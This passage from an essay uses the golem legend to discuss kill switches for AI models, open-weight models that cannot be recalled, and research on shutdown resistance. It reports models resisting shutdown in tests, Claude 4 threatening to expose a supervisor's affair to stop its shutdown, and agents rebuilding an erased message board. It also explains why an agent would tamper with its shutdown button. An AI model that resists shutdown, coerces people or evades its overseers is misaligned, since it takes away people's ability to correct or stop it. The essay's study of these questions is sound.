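People who have built their work around an AI model can't give it up as easily as Weisel's rabbi gave up golems after one bad Friday. Transformer points out that the June order came when the model was already in use, so it disrupted customers everywhere. The Lawfare analysis suggests that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman told his newsletter's readers that he had written the piece without help from Fable 5 because he had no choice.

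The more people depend on something, the more evidence they need before they will stop it. Suppose a model might cause $10 billion of damage, and withdrawing it for a few weeks would prevent the damage but cost its users $50 million. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 0.5 percent. If the users come to rely on the model so heavily that the same withdrawal would cost them $2 billion, the chance has to be above 20 percent. The switch works as well as before, but the people in charge of it now have good reason to wait, much as the owner in Chelm did, and the stronger evidence they need may arrive too late.

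Using the switch can also drive customers toward models that don't have one. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the order sent the message "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Customers who took that seriously would look for a model no government could withdraw, and such models are easy to find.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights as files for anyone to download. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help and pass copies to other people. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot delete the files from anyone else's machine.

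Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model that turns out to be dangerous, and 99 percent of them delete it. That leaves 100 copies, any one of which can be used to replace all the deleted ones. In the legends, by contrast, a rabbi who wants a second golem has to go back to the river for more clay and repeat the whole ritual. Sherwin (2007) suggests in *Golems in the Biotech Century* that one reason golems cannot reproduce is to keep them from multiplying out of control.

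Open-weight models are already popular. OpenRouter is a platform that passes users' requests to many models. According to another Lawfare article, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of the usage among its top models in 2026. These figures overstate the models' share of all AI use, because people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't go through OpenRouter.

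But the same traffic suggests a partial remedy. When people reach an open-weight model through a platform, a company usually runs it for them, and a government could order that company to stop. Private copies would survive, but far fewer people would use the model. Hardware offers another way to stop a model, since even a private copy needs chips and electricity. Chips with the kill switch that Rosen favors could in principle stop a copy wherever it was running, but only if its owner had bought those chips rather than older ones.

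### Whether a model obeys an order to stop

Arnold's rabbi never ordered his golem to let itself be destroyed, but researchers have tried something similar with language models. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reviews their results and the theory behind them.

The theory starts from the observation that a machine can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it carries on with its task and none if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press it, so the agent can expect 5 points. If it interferes with the button and cuts that chance to 10 percent, it can expect 9. An agent that only maximizes its expected points will therefore interfere, even if it has no fear of death. The same agent would press the button itself if being switched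 off earned it more points.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general version of this result. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button and has nothing against the tampering itself. Thorstad thinks some natural replies reject this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to finish its task but stop when asked.

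Thorstad also questions whether what serves one of an agent's goals serves its goals as a whole. Staying switched on may help a machine make money, but if it also has the goal of respecting people's wishes, that could count against resisting when they try to switch it off. This shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but not that developers know how to give a machine the second goal or make it outweigh the first.

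The most comprehensive tests so far are by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

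Much of this resistance disappeared when the models were told to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether, and o3 resisted in only 2 percent of runs. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent, and its rate fell to 2 percent only when the instructions put shutdown above every other instruction.

Thorstad's strongest criticism is that the models may not have understood the request. When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models and explained how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace them. If the models had been trying to save themselves, that explanation should have increased their resistance. They were probably trying to finish the math problems, as originally instructed.

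He also objects that the test involved no serious harm, that it was a single study of a single task, and that the persistent resistance came largely from one model. The last objection understates the other models' resistance a bit, since OpenAI's two models also resisted about nine times in ten until someone told them not to. An owner who has to think of the right instruction beforehand is in much the same position as the rabbi's wife, who forgot to tell Yossele when to stop pouring.

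Confusion can't explain every result. In another test, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The model evidently understood what was about to happen, and unlike a mute golem, it could use language to make a threat. But one threat in a contrived situation is little basis for predicting how AI systems will behave in real ones.

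Thorstad concludes that none of this gives much support to the claim that matters most for human survival, that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions are leading to a catastrophe. He is right that the evidence falls far short of that claim, but nobody can safely test it directly, so the evidence will always have to come from smaller cases. The tests also used models from 2025, which more capable ones have since replaced.

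The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a case from outside the laboratory, though nobody ordered the agents to shut down. When OpenAI's staff erased the agents' message board, the agents soon had another one. Clearer wording would not have prevented this. Staff had interrupted the group's work without ending it, which can't happen with a golem because it works alone and no others can continue its work.

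Thorstad also argues that the technical methods for making agents accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make the agents worse at their jobs. Developers in a race would be reluctant to accept worse performance, especially if a carefully worded instruction seemed to work well enough.

### The golem as reassurance

Some writers find the golem comforting because its maker can stop it. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe made this argument about biotechnology in an interview, proto.life's *Ancient Fables for the Neobiological Age* (2017). In Mary Shelley's novel, he says, nobody can stop Frankenstein's creature, which is still alive at the end. The rabbi who made the golem, by contrast, "had built into his creation a kill switch". Wolpe concludes that people are often very bad at predicting risks, so they need a way to take a technology back.

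He had been thinking about such questions since at least 2010. In July of that year he spoke at the first public meeting of a US presidential commission on bioethics, according to Emory Magazine's *From Lab to Life*. The meeting was about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms. Two months earlier, scientists had announced a bacterial cell with an entirely synthetic genome. *Fiction, facts and values of synthetic biology* (2010), a post from that month on Emory University's eScienceCommons blog, quotes his view that *Frankenstein* came from a Christian culture with "underpinnings of suspicion and worry about technology". He said Jewish thinkers had been much more welcoming.

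In Wolpe's response to the commission's report, *Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues*, he recalls warning the members that synthetic biology changes organisms too fast for the reflection and self-correction that selective breeding allows. This fits with his later argument, because people who can't correct their mistakes gradually have a greater need for a kill switch, though that need doesn't mean anybody has built one that works.

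In 2012, *Embodied artificial evolution* still described the kill switch as a recognized problem that synthetic biologists were approaching in various ways. One idea was a "suicide gene", which makes a cell destroy itself. The paper warns that anything able to evolve may find solutions its designers never thought of, so even a very good switch can fail. If it fails in one cell in a million, about a thousand cells in a flask of a billion will survive and multiply. A golem doesn't pose this problem, because it is stopped by erasing one letter on its forehead and isn't part of a population in which some members might have lost that switch.

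Sherwin goes further than Wolpe, writing that the golem "always remains under the control of its creator" because the creator can always destroy it. He knows that golems endanger their makers in some stories, so by control he can only mean that the golem comes to an end. This definition is too weak, because it counts Arnold's rabbi as in control of the golem that crushed him.

In *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, the political scientist Charles Rubin (2013) criticizes an earlier book by Sherwin for treating modern versions of the story as typical, when most golems were neither useful nor dangerous. Rubin dates the dangerous golem slightly too late, since he credits it mostly to twentieth-century works and Arnold's letter of 1674 already describes one. But he is right that a reassuring story about a servant that can be switched off is a poor summary of Jewish teaching on artificial life.

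Rubin also offers a different explanation for why the older stories contain so little trouble. Only people of exceptional piety and learning could make a golem, so they had discipline before they had power. Modern engineers don't have to meet that condition. Wolpe cautions that "we can't ask legends to do too much," but he shares some of Rubin's concern. In the 2017 interview, he complains that genetics students get virtually no training in the moral side of their work.

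Sherwin answers that makers need wisdom, including the wisdom to know when to stop. He supports this with a traditional kind of pun that treats Hebrew letters as numbers. The letters of *golem*, in one spelling, add up to 73 (3 + 30 + 40), as do those of *hokhmah*, "wisdom" (8 + 20 + 40 + 5). In his book, he lists signs that it is time to stop creating, such as inventions that run amok and servants that become our masters. Rubin replies that a wise maker should be able to stop long before things get that bad.
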